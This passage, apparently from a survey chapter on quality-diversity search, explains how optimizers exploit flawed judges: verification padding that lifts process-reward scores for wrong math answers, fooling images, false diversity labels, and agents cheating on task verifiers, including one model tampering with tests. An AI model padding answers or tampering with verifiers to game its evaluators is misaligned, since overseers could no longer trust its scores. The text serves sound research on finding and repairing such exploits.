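Verification padding works because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a solution has *k* steps with a mean score of *r̄*, and an edit adds *m* steps with a mean score of *ū*. The original scores add up to *kr̄* and the new ones to *mū*, so the mean changes by

$$\frac{k\bar{r} + m\bar{u}}{k+m} - \bar{r} = \frac{m}{k+m}(\bar{u} - \bar{r}).$$

The mean rises whenever the added steps score better than the existing ones did on average. They don't have to help solve the problem.

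A correct solution might have four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, for a mean of 0.75. An edit changes the final answer to a wrong number. The process reward model lowers the last step's score to 0.3 because of the error, and the mean drops to 0.65. The edit also adds six bland checking steps that each score 0.95. These raise the mean by 6/10 × (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.18, to 0.83, which is 0.08 higher than the correct solution's mean.

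Two added steps would have brought the mean back to exactly 0.75, so the edit becomes an exploit when it adds three or more. The mean stays below 0.95 however many steps the edit adds, so padding gains less than 0.20 in this example.

The minimum, by contrast, falls from 0.6 for the correct solution to 0.3 for the edited one, and adding good steps cannot raise it. An exploit works against the minimum only if the edit changes the lowest-scoring step itself. This can happen if the original final step was the weakest and the process reward model gives the wrong version a higher score.

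### How many mechanisms the ten cells hold

The ten exploited cells could reflect several flaws or just one. To find out what was raising the scores, Shihab and Afrin ran the search again with five plainer edits, each of which made the answer wrong by adding 2 to the last number. Three also damaged the reasoning by changing a number in the middle, dropping a step, or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two added only empty filler or a restatement of the goal.

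All 47 exploits that this search found with the mean came from the two edits that added text. Filler was enough, so the persuasive wording in the original edits was unnecessary. Any added text works if it scores above the solution's average.

That control doesn't show which types of exploit are in the original ten cells. When Shihab and Afrin later searched about half of the problems, all 20 exploits they found were verification padding. But each edit type has only five cells, so at least five of the ten exploited cells in the main run must belong to other types, and Shihab and Afrin don't list them. Three of the other types also add text and could raise the mean in the same way. Nearby overwrite adds no text, so any exploit of that type must come from the process reward model scoring a wrong number above the right one.

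The evidence therefore establishes one mechanism: averaging lets good steps make up for a bad one. All ten cells may share this mechanism. The exploits against the minimum show a second flaw, because adding steps alone can't produce them, but their gains on the Qwen model were small.

Every exploit that raised the Qwen model's mean score also raised the Llama-based model's score, and 93% of the exploits that worked on the Llama-based model also worked on the Qwen model. A tester who varied only the model would have found mostly the same exploits, though the gains in score differed greatly between the two models.

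### The same number of tests without an archive

Shihab and Afrin compared MAP-Elites with three other ways of using 45 tests per problem: searching only for the largest gain, making edits at random, and working through every combination of type and size. They repeated the comparison on the 54 problems they had set aside for evaluation and averaged the best gain from each problem.

| Search | Exploit coverage, main comparison | Exploit coverage, 54 problems | Mean best gain, 54 problems |
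|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.021 |
| Random edits | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Every combination | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.024 |

In the main comparison, the single-objective search found exploits in 3 cells, MAP-Elites in 10, and random edits and a simple checklist in 12 each. Trying a variety of edits clearly helped, but random edits and the checklist provided that variety at least as well as MAP-Elites did, so the result is not evidence that an archive is needed to find exploits. Shihab and Afrin draw the same conclusion and instead argue that the archive is useful as an organized record.

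The size of the grid explains much of this. In an earlier run on 67 problems, MAP-Elites filled an average of 18 cells per problem and used its other tests on cells it had already visited. A checklist can try all 25 cells once in 25 tests, leaving 20 of the 45 tests for further attempts. If each of the two descriptors had 100 levels, there would be 10,000 cells, and a checklist with 45 tests would cover less than 1% of them.

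A checklist also requires the tester to know in advance which cell a candidate belongs in. That is easy when the edit defines the cell, because adding a long repeated assertion puts the candidate in the cell for long repeated assertions. It is much harder with a robot's gait, because the tester has to run the simulator to see how the feet touch the ground. A comparison on robots could therefore favor MAP-Elites even though this one did not.

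The differences among the three broad searches are small. Random edits reached two more cells than MAP-Elites in the main comparison and the same number on the 54 problems. The checklist reached two more cells than MAP-Elites in both comparisons. The gap between these three methods and the single-objective search is much larger in both comparisons.

The single-objective search also found weaker exploits, and its mean best gain was less than half that of the other searches. One likely reason is that 45 tests leave little room to refine an exploit, so starting with the right type of edit matters more. If the search settles early on a type that doesn't work for a problem, it has few tests left for the types that do.

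However, more cells didn't necessarily mean more flaws. Padding was the most common exploit, and if even one of the three cells from the single-objective search held it, a tester could have discovered the averaging flaw from that cell alone. The other searches would then have shown more about which edits exploit that flaw, but perhaps no other flaws in the model.

Optimizing for the score alone can do far more damage over a full training run. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on competition math problems, with process reward models supplying the reward. The trained models received rewards above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

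Those figures aren't directly comparable with a gain of 0.294 from a single edit, because training can change everything a language model writes, while Shihab and Afrin's search could apply only five kinds of edit. But they show that a severe exploit of a process reward model doesn't require an archive. Tiwari and colleagues also found that different process reward models missed different kinds of corrupted reasoning, so a tester who stopped at the shortcut that raised the score most could overlook other weaknesses.

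### Images that fool a classifier

More than a decade earlier, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had used MAP-Elites against a learned scoring model in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, on a grid far too large for 45 tests. They evolved images for AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes such as starfish, baseball and breeds of dog. AlexNet gives each image a confidence score for every class.

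The search gave each class its own cell and used the network's confidence in that class as the score. It stored each new image in every cell where the image scored higher than the current one, so one image could occupy several cells.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for images that people would recognize. Most of the images they got looked like nothing in particular, but the network classified them with high confidence. These images are exploits of the network, because it labels a pattern as a starfish with near certainty when no person would see one.

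The number of classes the exploits filled depended on how the program drew the images. One version set the color of each pixel separately, which produced images like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was about 22%, though images in 45 classes reached at least 99%. In the other version, a small network calculated each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

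The two versions used the same cells, score and replacement rule, so the difference came from which kinds of images mutation could easily produce. A rule that preserves variety can't fill a cell with an exploit if the program rarely generates exploits that belong in that cell.

Exploits were also harder to find in some parts of the grid. Images for the many dog and cat classes earned low confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned these animals better because it was trained on so many images of them. Another possibility is that an image had to look like one breed and unlike all the related ones, since the network divides its confidence among the classes.

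### One flaw or a thousand

A single flaw could explain the high confidence in most of the 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the network relies on features that distinguish one class from another and doesn't need the rest of the object. Their starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and their baseball image had red stitching on white. Removing some of the repeated elements from images with repeating patterns often lowered confidence a little, which suggests that repeated details raised the network's confidence whether or not they formed a sensible whole.

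Under that explanation, the general flaw is the same in every class, but the features that exploit it vary. Within a run, closely related classes often got similar images. For example, one pattern received high confidence for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of toy dog. Separate runs found different patterns for the same classes. The archive from one run therefore overstated the variety of exploits where several cells held near-copies, and understated it where the classifier could be fooled in more ways than the one image stored for a class showed.

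Nguyen and colleagues also tried something close to the patch test. They added 9,000 fooling images to the training data as a separate class, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. The median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. One repair seems to have removed most of the exploits, which would suggest a single mechanism.

But the repair was too broad to show that. The researchers gave the retrained network 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same drawing method. The network put 45 of them in the new class of computer-drawn images, so it had learned to spot the drawing method. The researchers also repeated the retraining for 15 rounds on a simpler network that reads handwritten digits, and evolution still produced unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

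### Aiming at one class at a time

None of this establishes that the network was fooled because the search rewarded diversity. Nguyen and colleagues report, without showing the data, that evolution aimed at one class gave the same results. They say they chose MAP-Elites because it used less computing power. They also tried gradient ascent, which keeps no archive and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in a chosen class. It produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

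Those fooling images, found by a different search method, looked different from both kinds that evolution had produced. A tester who wants variety may therefore gain more from running several different methods than from adding cells to one of them.

The same team made a fuller comparison in Innovation Engines, a companion project that used nearly the same setup to generate interesting pictures. This is the 2015 experiment that Mouret and Clune cite. MAP-Elites produced images that received higher confidence scores than those from a separate search for each class, probably because of goal switching.

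The finding is compatible with the claim that both methods fool the network. Evolution toward one class may produce fooling images often enough to demonstrate the flaw, but with lower average confidence than MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites also covers 1,000 classes in a single run, while evolving toward one class at a time takes 1,000 runs. This is an advantage for someone who wants an exploit in every class, but one class is enough to show that the network can be fooled.

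Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean more exploits, because a search could raise it by drawing a better strawberry as well as by making a better fooling pattern. The Innovation Engines project counted both as progress. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) applied the same approach to solid objects and asked people what they saw. Objects that scored higher tended to be easier for people to recognize, so in that setting higher confidence partly reflected real improvement.

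Their scoring rule may have helped. The program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the network's six confidences together. An object that earns 0.9 from every angle scores 0.53, while one that earns 0.9 from five angles and 0.1 from the sixth scores only 0.06, although its mean confidence is 0.77. Like taking the minimum of the step scores in a math solution, multiplying makes it hard for high scores to compensate for a low one. Lehman, Risi and Clune adopted the rule because it improved results in early trials, but did not test whether it prevented exploits.

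*Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) reports that an archive built in layers can also produce solutions that are less likely to fool neural networks. Both projects kept the diversity pressure and changed how the search built or scored candidates. To find out whether diversity pressure itself increases fooling, researchers would have to hold those choices fixed, give MAP-Elites and the single-class searches the same total number of tests, and ask people which high-confidence images they recognize.

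## When the search games its measure of diversity or its judge

Rewarding diversity gives an optimizer a second number to raise. If the measure of diversity is flawed, a solution can enter the archive by seeming different, whatever its score. Suppose a designer sorts walking robots by their number of legs. A two-legged robot that grows a stub too short to touch the ground counts as three-legged and fills an empty cell in the archive, though it walks exactly as before.

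The stub creates false diversity, meaning variety in the measurements that doesn't reflect any difference the designer cares about. The search benefits from it only because the designer rewards diversity. A judge, by contrast, can be fooled under any kind of search, as happened when padding raised the scores of wrong math solutions. When a judge is fooled, the question is whether an archive spreads the mistake further.

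### Puzzles with false labels

The clearest case of false diversity in an archive comes from a system that writes programming puzzles. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *ACES*, listed ten programming skills, such as string manipulation and recursion, and gave every combination of skills its own cell. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. The system works like this:

1. The program picks a combination of skills at random and finds three existing puzzles with similar combinations.
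2. A language model reads these examples and writes a new puzzle, with a solution, that should require the chosen skills.
3. The program runs the solution to check that it works.
4. A language model acting as labeler lists the skills the puzzle requires, and the puzzle goes into the matching cell.

Step 3 catches broken solutions but not wrong labels. Dharna and colleagues describe a test in which the archive began with only three puzzles. The model that wrote the puzzles started adding comments that listed skills the code didn't need. The labeler copied the skills from the comments, and most of the cells filled with simple programs whose labels made them look more advanced than they were.

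Sampling from the archive helped the false labels spread. Pourcel and colleagues explain that the mislabeled puzzles often had rare combinations of skills, so the program chose them as examples more often, and new puzzles picked up the same misleading descriptions. Any system that samples cells equally favors items in sparse cells. For example, a puzzle alone in its cell is chosen 200 times as often as each puzzle in a cell of 200.

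Starting with three puzzles probably made the problem worse, because the model had few correctly labeled examples to imitate. In the first published version of ACES, one of the three examples always came from a set of 636 existing puzzles. The case shows that false labels can take over an archive, but not how often they would in normal use.

Labeling errors are also common in rare cells even when nothing in the puzzle is misleading. If one puzzle in 1,000 really needed a certain combination of skills, and the labeler wrongly assigned that combination to one in 100 of the others, about ten of every eleven puzzles in that cell would be mislabeled.

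Pourcel and colleagues addressed this by having a model describe each finished puzzle in a separate step, without seeing the target skills. Dharna and colleagues give a slightly different account of the fix, in which the labeler sees only the code. Either way, text written to match the target can no longer influence the label.

The model still made ordinary labeling errors. In a later version with 20 skills, Pourcel and colleagues labeled 60 puzzles by hand and compared their labels with the model's. About 71% of the skills the model listed were correct, and it found 75% of the skills the researchers had listed. The model usually listed two or three skills per puzzle. If its errors were independent, all the listed skills would be correct for about half of the puzzles with two listed skills and 36% of those with three.

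The researchers therefore also measured variety in ways that ACES was not designed to increase. They used two other models to turn each puzzle into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated the average distance between puzzles. ACES produced more variety than the competing methods on both measures. One competitor had sorted its archive by one model's embeddings, and its advantage on that measure largely disappeared on the other. This is good evidence that the puzzles from ACES really differed, though it doesn't confirm that a particular puzzle needs the skills on its label.

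### Screens that always look new

False diversity can also arise without a language model or a grid. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, where players can go a long time without any sign of progress. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. The program stored shrunken screenshots and, much as in novelty search, rewarded any screen that differed enough from its closest matches among them.

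According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent quickly left the starting room, then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked around. If the water had eight frames of animation, the flowers had four, and two characters could each stand in 20 places, the same view could produce 8 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 12,800 different screens. The agent could collect these screens more easily than it could walk to the next town.

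Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. The fix worked because the animations changed the screen less than a new place did. In a game where an important event changes only a few pixels, the same fix could keep that event from counting as new.

An agent rewarded for novelty may keep watching random static because every frame is new, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates two kinds of uncertainty that a simple novelty reward treats the same. An agent can reduce its uncertainty about an unfamiliar room by exploring it, but not its uncertainty about the next frame of static, which doesn't depend on anything it could learn. The paper proposes rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their errors. Static never becomes more predictable, so watching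 it should earn little reward.

Noise can also make exploration look more thorough than it is. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that received a novelty bonus with one that aimed at a goal, in a set of rooms, one of which produced random observations. After 300,000 steps, the bonus agent had covered 91% of the 371 possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent. But the noise had created many of those states, and the bonus agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room. The noise did little practical harm, lowering the bonus agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

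Better optimization doesn't remove the problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyzes a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine or play with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display permanently off. If the agent skips the inspection, the display shows partly random digits and colors according to a rule the agent already knows.

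One of the rewards they study pays less each time an observation repeats:

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has already seen that observation. Seeing four different observations earns 4, while seeing the same one four times earns about 2.8. An agent that inspects the machine sees almost nothing but blanks afterward, so the display yields more reward in the long run. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that earns the most reward skips the inspection. Rewarding surprising observations leads to the same choice.

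They also show when a reward for exploration works. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agent rules none of them out, a reward for the total information it gains about which one is true always favors a policy that learns strictly more. Playing with the display would earn no such reward, because the display reveals nothing about the alarm.

Archives of robots could have a similar problem if tests involve chance. When a robot's stopping place depends on a random push, near-copies that walk the same way might land in different cells, so one behavior could fill many cells.

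### Varied answers from language models

Developers now also reward diversity when they train language models, because training for quality alone tends to make a model's answers more similar. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model on grade-school math with one reward for a correct final answer and another for differences among its responses. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one response it correctly counted a character's coins, then began an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of 5.

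Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the question. The model still added irrelevant text but made it look related. For example, after correctly adding up a man's lunch and coffee breaks, it invented a problem about walking the man's dog. The behavior stopped when the researchers replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that scored the whole response, so the safety of the diversity reward depends on how reliable that reward model is.

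The formula for diversity can also be at fault when every answer is legitimate. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city to visit, 100 times each:

| Reward during training | Different cities | Most frequent cities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average distance between answers | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 |
| Quality and a measure that penalizes overlap | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22 |

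Measuring diversity by average distance favors two far-apart groups of near-copies over evenly spread answers. If four answers are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, the average distance between pairs is 0.56. If two sit at each end, it rises to 0.67, even though there are only two different answers. Chen and colleagues prefer to measure diversity with the determinant of a table of similarities. For two answers with similarity *s*, it equals 1 − *s*², which is zero if the answers are identical.

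*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards diversity only in correct solutions, because on hard problems a model can earn a diversity reward much more easily than a correctness reward. This stops a model from trading correctness for variety, but it would not by itself stop the padding that Chen and colleagues saw, because the padded responses had correct answers.

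*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds more defenses. A response gets no diversity credit unless its quality passes a threshold, and it loses reward for excessive length, the wrong language or formatting tricks. The method also measures the distance from each response to its nearest neighbor, so a copy of another response earns no diversity credit, even if it is far from a second group of responses. But each penalty targets a trick the designers already know about, and Chen and colleagues' first patch shows how a model can adapt to a new rule.

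### When the judge is wrong

Rainbow Teaming, a system that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses MAP-Elites to collect varied prompts that test whether a language model gives unsafe responses. In its first version, a scoring model estimated how likely each response was to be unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search also found prompts that made the scoring model rate safe responses as unsafe. The archive filled with entries that were useless as tests. The team switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring them separately, which was harder to fool.

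The replacement rule in MAP-Elites may help explain why. If the scoring model wrongly gives a useless entry 0.99, a real finding that scores 0.95 can't replace it, and the search can keep generating similar entries from it. A judge that compares the two responses directly has another chance to choose correctly whenever a new candidate competes for the cell. Dharna and colleagues don't report how many cells the useless entries filled or how much the new judge reduced that number.

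Even without an archive, optimizing a single score from a flawed judge can spread one exploit across many prompts. Dharna and colleagues retell how a team at OpenAI accidentally overtrained a language model to score highly with a second model that rated how positive a text was. Wedding parties got very high ratings, so the language model learned to steer its stories toward them. People later tried different openings, all from fiction, and every one led to a wedding.

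*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes archives of creative writing in which a language model judged each text's quality and category. When people rated a sample of the texts, their ratings suggested that some search methods exploited the judge more often than others.

An archive can also spread mistakes through breeding. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DéjàQ*, use a version of MAP-Elites to evolve math problems for training a language model. Each cell holds problems about one setting, such as science or the environment. The score is highest for problems that the model solves about half the time:

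$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model's answer matches the stored one. If the stored answer is nonsense, the model never matches it and the problem scores zero. An ambiguous problem can score much higher. In one of Röpke and colleagues' examples, the model has to work out how long a fog bank takes to cross a city 72 miles wide if its speed falls uniformly by half. The stored answer is 384 minutes, which is correct if the speed falls steadily over time. If it falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399 minutes. A model that chose each reading half the time would give the problem the highest possible score, 0.25, though the model might have nothing to learn except which reading the author meant.

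The categories can overstate variety as well. In another example, a language model moves a problem from the environmental category to the scientific one by having the fog cross an experimental field instead of a city. The numbers and the answer stay the same, so the two cells contain the same math. The designers asked for this, and practice with unfamiliar wording may help the model.

Röpke and colleagues warn that errors can build up when flawed problems are repeatedly used as parents. To limit this, their program is less likely to choose problems with a long history of mutation, periodically replaces the contents of some cells with clean problems from the original set, and rejects new problems whose wording is too close to their parent's. The last rule blocks trivial rewording, but a new problem can still pass if it changes the setting, say from a city to a laboratory, and keeps the same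 math.

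## What a collection of exploits is good for

The exploits that spoil an archive of math problems or prompts are what a tester wants to find. Each one reveals a flaw that someone can fix before a player, a training run or another search exploits it.

### From a braking simulator to a search for tests

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to write control programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming plane hooks onto a cable, and the program sets the brake pressure for every 10 meters of cable that runs out. A simulator tested each program on 25 combinations of aircraft mass and speed (Feldt 1999, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*). It added up penalties for stopping too late, overstraining the cable or the plane's hook, and slowing the pilot too sharply. Lower totals were better, and programs got no reward for braking differently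 from one another.

Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. The simulator was mishandling extreme values, though accounts differ on how. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded these as zero. The programs then earned a perfect score because zero force causes no strain. Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, says instead that the programs returned "not a number", a special value for undefined results.

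The exploit worked so well that every program in the population soon used it. This made it easy to notice, and tracing one simulated landing was enough to find the cause. Feldt's team repaired the simulator, reviewed it for similar faults and restarted the experiment. The search had made one flaw obvious, but it was no use for finding others until the team fixed that one.

Feldt later used evolved programs as a source of information. In the 1999 paper, he took the best program from each of 400 runs and tested it on 10,000 simulated landings. None of the 400 overstrained the cable, so the client might be able to use a weaker and cheaper one. Many failures clustered near a few combinations of mass and speed, because the requirements limited the force on the hook only at those points. Feldt suggested asking the client whether this was intended. The runs used 16 different settings, but the search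 did not reward variety.

Feldt's 2002 workbench assembles tests from small pieces of code, searches for tests with features it has not seen before, and shows them to the developer, who decides whether the software behaved correctly. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt's work later gained recognition as an early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies optimizers to tasks such as finding bugs. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) describes a later system that generated tests with novelty search and MAP-Elites. These methods produced more diverse tests than a single-objective search, although more diverse tests don't necessarily reveal more flaws.

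### Fixing flaws in batches

A team that fixes one flaw at a time may not know how many are left. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' model allowed. They patched the model, and the next search broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. If the first search had returned both exploits, they could have fixed both flaws at the same time.

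The time saved depends on how long each round of repairs takes. Suppose a search takes one day and a round of repairs takes a week, mostly waiting for review and release. Finding and fixing five flaws one after another takes 40 days. If a three-day search finds all five, the team can fix them in one round and finish in 10 days. If repairs were instant, the first approach would take five days and the second would take three.

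Seeing several exploits together can also lead to a better repair. A designer who sees only one robot fall forward, and it is 1.8 meters tall, might ban tall robots. Seeing robots of many heights do the same suggests that the problem is how the score measures distance. In this case, repeats of the same exploit help diagnose the flaw, even though they make the archive look more varied than it is.

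In their hockey study, Fuchs and colleagues argue for finding exploits in batches, since RAID can move on to another strategy without waiting for developers to change the goalie. Playtesters can also give RAID a list of known strategies at the start, such as exploits that developers have not yet fixed or shots that they want players to use, and RAID then searches for different ones.

But a batch collected before a repair can't contain exploits that the repair itself creates. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, compared one large repair with a series of smaller ones. They worked with verifiers, programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. They first moved each verifier out of the agent's reach and then improved it in one of two ways:

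- In the batch method, a language model collected up to 15 successful attacks on the verifier, and another model instance used them to make a single repair.
- In the repeated method, the attacker looked for one exploit, the other model instance repaired it, and the attacker then tried the repaired verifier. This could continue for 15 rounds.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then tried three times to cheat on each of 102 command-line tasks. In some tests it could also read the verifier's code.

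| Verifier | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with the code visible | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Batch, with checks that honest solutions still pass | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Batch, without those checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated, with checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The repeated method gave better protection but cost about six times as much, at $1.45 per task compared with $0.24. Much of the improvement came in the first two rounds, after which the success rate without access to the code had fallen to 18.3%.

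One task shows why the order mattered. Both methods replaced tests that an agent could tamper with, but the new tests relied on a software component that the agent could still alter. The repeated method's attacks on the new tests exposed this dependence, and the method then removed it. The batch method missed it because its attacks had ended before the new tests existed. When Claude Opus 5 could read the code, it beat the batch version in all three attempts and the repeated version in none.

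This experiment does not show that rewarding diversity is useless for repair. The batch method did not reward attacks for differing, so several of its 15 attacks could have used the same flaw. It also made only one repair, while the repeated method could make up to 15. A tester could combine the two approaches by collecting a varied batch, repairing the flaws it reveals, and then searching again.

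Variety in each batch is useful. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that many tasks had several independent exploits. For example, agents found three ways to fake the installation of a virtual display, and a repair aimed at one would have left the other two usable.

The same flaw can also appear in many tasks, so one repair may fix it in all of them. Zhong and colleagues hardened 100 tasks that used the same kind of verifier, sharing repairs among them. The final verifier for one task included repairs from 13 other tasks but none from its own.

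Repairs can also reject honest work, which a count of blocked exploits doesn't measure. On a different set of 77 tasks, Zhong and colleagues' repairs reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 76.1% to 65.2%. The final version of the shared verifier blocked every attack in the evaluation, but it also blocked every honest solution until the researchers removed two of its defenses.

### Impossible cells as alarms

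A designer can't watch thousands of elites, but can mark in advance the cells that no legitimate solution should fill. If one fills, the simulator or the measurements are faulty, or the designer was wrong about what is possible. A single-objective search gives no such warning because it doesn't record which kinds of behavior should be missing.

A filled cell is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the optimizer found an exploit. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows set off this kind of alarm when it filled the cell for no foot contact. It was a false alarm, because the simulator was working properly. Cully's team still learned something about the robot, and they needed only one video to resolve the question. Babak Hodjat's suspiciously short set of rules, which proved correct in every case, was a similar false alarm that did not involve a grid.

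Measurement errors can also cause false alarms. If a sensor misses light touches, a robot that walks normally could be placed in the cell for robots whose feet never touch the ground.

The more serious weakness is that most exploits may land in ordinary cells and never be flagged. A robot that falls forward belongs in an ordinary cell for its height and weight. Feldt's braking programs, which stood out because they scored too well too soon, might also have landed in ordinary cells if he had sorted them by where the plane stopped.

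A better descriptor could expose some of these exploits. If Karl Sims had used a grid that compared the energy a creature supplied with the energy of its movement, the swimmers that exploited his simulator's errors might have landed in a cell for physically impossible motion. The same grid would not have exposed his falling creatures, which used only the energy they had from starting upright.

An empty cell is also weak evidence that a simulator is sound. The search may never have produced a candidate that could reach the cell, or it may have run out of time. A designer can test whether the search detects errors by planting a known one in a copy of the simulator and checking whether the search fills the cell.

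Testers of AI agents can make a task impossible on purpose. In ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, the instructions for a programming task conflict with the tests. For example, the instructions might say to round a number down when the tests require rounding up. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass indicates cheating. This avoids the uncertainty over the elbow-walker, because the designer creates the contradiction and doesn't have to guess what is possible. But the method reveals only the exploits that an agent uses on the altered tasks.

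### Retraining on archived exploits

Shihab and Afrin tested whether an archive helps to repair a flawed judge. They divided the 107 math problems from their main search into 53 for repair and 54 for evaluation. MAP-Elites found 20 exploits on the first group, and Shihab and Afrin used these to retrain the process reward model. Each pair of solutions added a penalty during training:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{original}} + m)$$

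Here *m*, set to 0.10, is the margin by which the correct solution should outscore the wrong, edited one. If the correct solution scores 0.60 and the edited one 0.75, the penalty is 0.25. It would be zero only if the edited solution scored 0.50 or less. A second part of the training objective kept the model's scores for ordinary solutions close to their original values, so the model couldn't reduce the penalty just by scoring everything low.

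Shihab and Afrin then ran a new search on the 54 evaluation problems. They repeated the process with training exploits from three other sources: random edits, a checklist of every combination, and a search for only the strongest exploits. Each source could supply up to 20 exploits. MAP-Elites supplied 20, and the others supplied 13.

| Source of training exploits | Problems with an exploit, out of 54 | Mean best gain |
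|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 8 | 0.021 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2 to 4 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Random edits | 2 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Every combination | 2 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Strongest only | 2 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary solutions only | 8 | 0.021 |

Training on exploits clearly helped, since training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. But the other sources did at least as well as the archive with fewer examples, though the difference between two and four problems is too small to show that the archive was worse. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the improvement came from training on exploits and that the archive's value is in organizing them.

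The experiment could not have shown much benefit from diversity, because all 20 archived exploits were verification padding. Retraining on them tested whether a repair for one kind of edit works on new problems, but it could not test whether a varied archive can fix several flaws at once. Shihab and Afrin had planned to leave one type of edit out of training and test the model on it, but they chose padding, which left no exploits to train on.

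The repair also left some severe exploits in place. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212 across the three repair runs, so even the least successful run reduced it to about two-thirds of its original size. The retrained model became better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores became less accurate estimates of whether a solution was right. A developer who only compares solutions might accept that loss of accuracy, but one who rejects solutions below a fixed score would have to choose a new threshold.

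### What coverage can guarantee

Visitation coverage and exploit coverage describe what a search found, so a tester who has repaired most of an archive's cells can't use them to judge how safe the whole system is. Shihab and Afrin define a third fraction, here called repaired coverage (ρ<sub>rep</sub>), which counts only cells where the tester has established that no exploit gains more than some small amount ε.

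Repairs can also make other cells worse. Let *U* be the largest severity among the unrepaired cells before the repair, and let ζ be the largest increase that the repair causes in any of them. The average severity over all cells then satisfies

$$\text{average} \leq \rho_{\text{rep}}\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho_{\text{rep}})(U+\zeta).$$

The share of cells with a severity above ε is at most 1 − ρ<sub>rep</sub>, because only unrepaired cells can exceed it. For the worst cell, however, the guarantee is

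$$\text{worst} \leq \max(\varepsilon,\; U+\zeta),$$

which does not contain the coverage at all. The table applies these formulas to an invented grid of 25 cells, with ε = 0.02, *U* = 0.30 and ζ = 0.05.

| Repaired cells | Limit on the average | Limit on the share above 0.02 | Limit on the worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 25 | 0.086 | 20% | 0.35 |
| 24 of 25 | 0.033 | 4% | 0.35 |

Repairing four more cells improves the first two guarantees but not the third, because the one cell left unrepaired could be the worst. Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based only on coverage can avoid this. If every cell has the same severity and a tester repairs all but one perfectly, coverage is nearly complete but the worst severity has not changed.

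They also illustrated the problem on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities of up to 1. They explored the grid with MAP-Elites and set the severity of every cell it reached to 0.017, as if each repair had worked.

| Tests | Coverage | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
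| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

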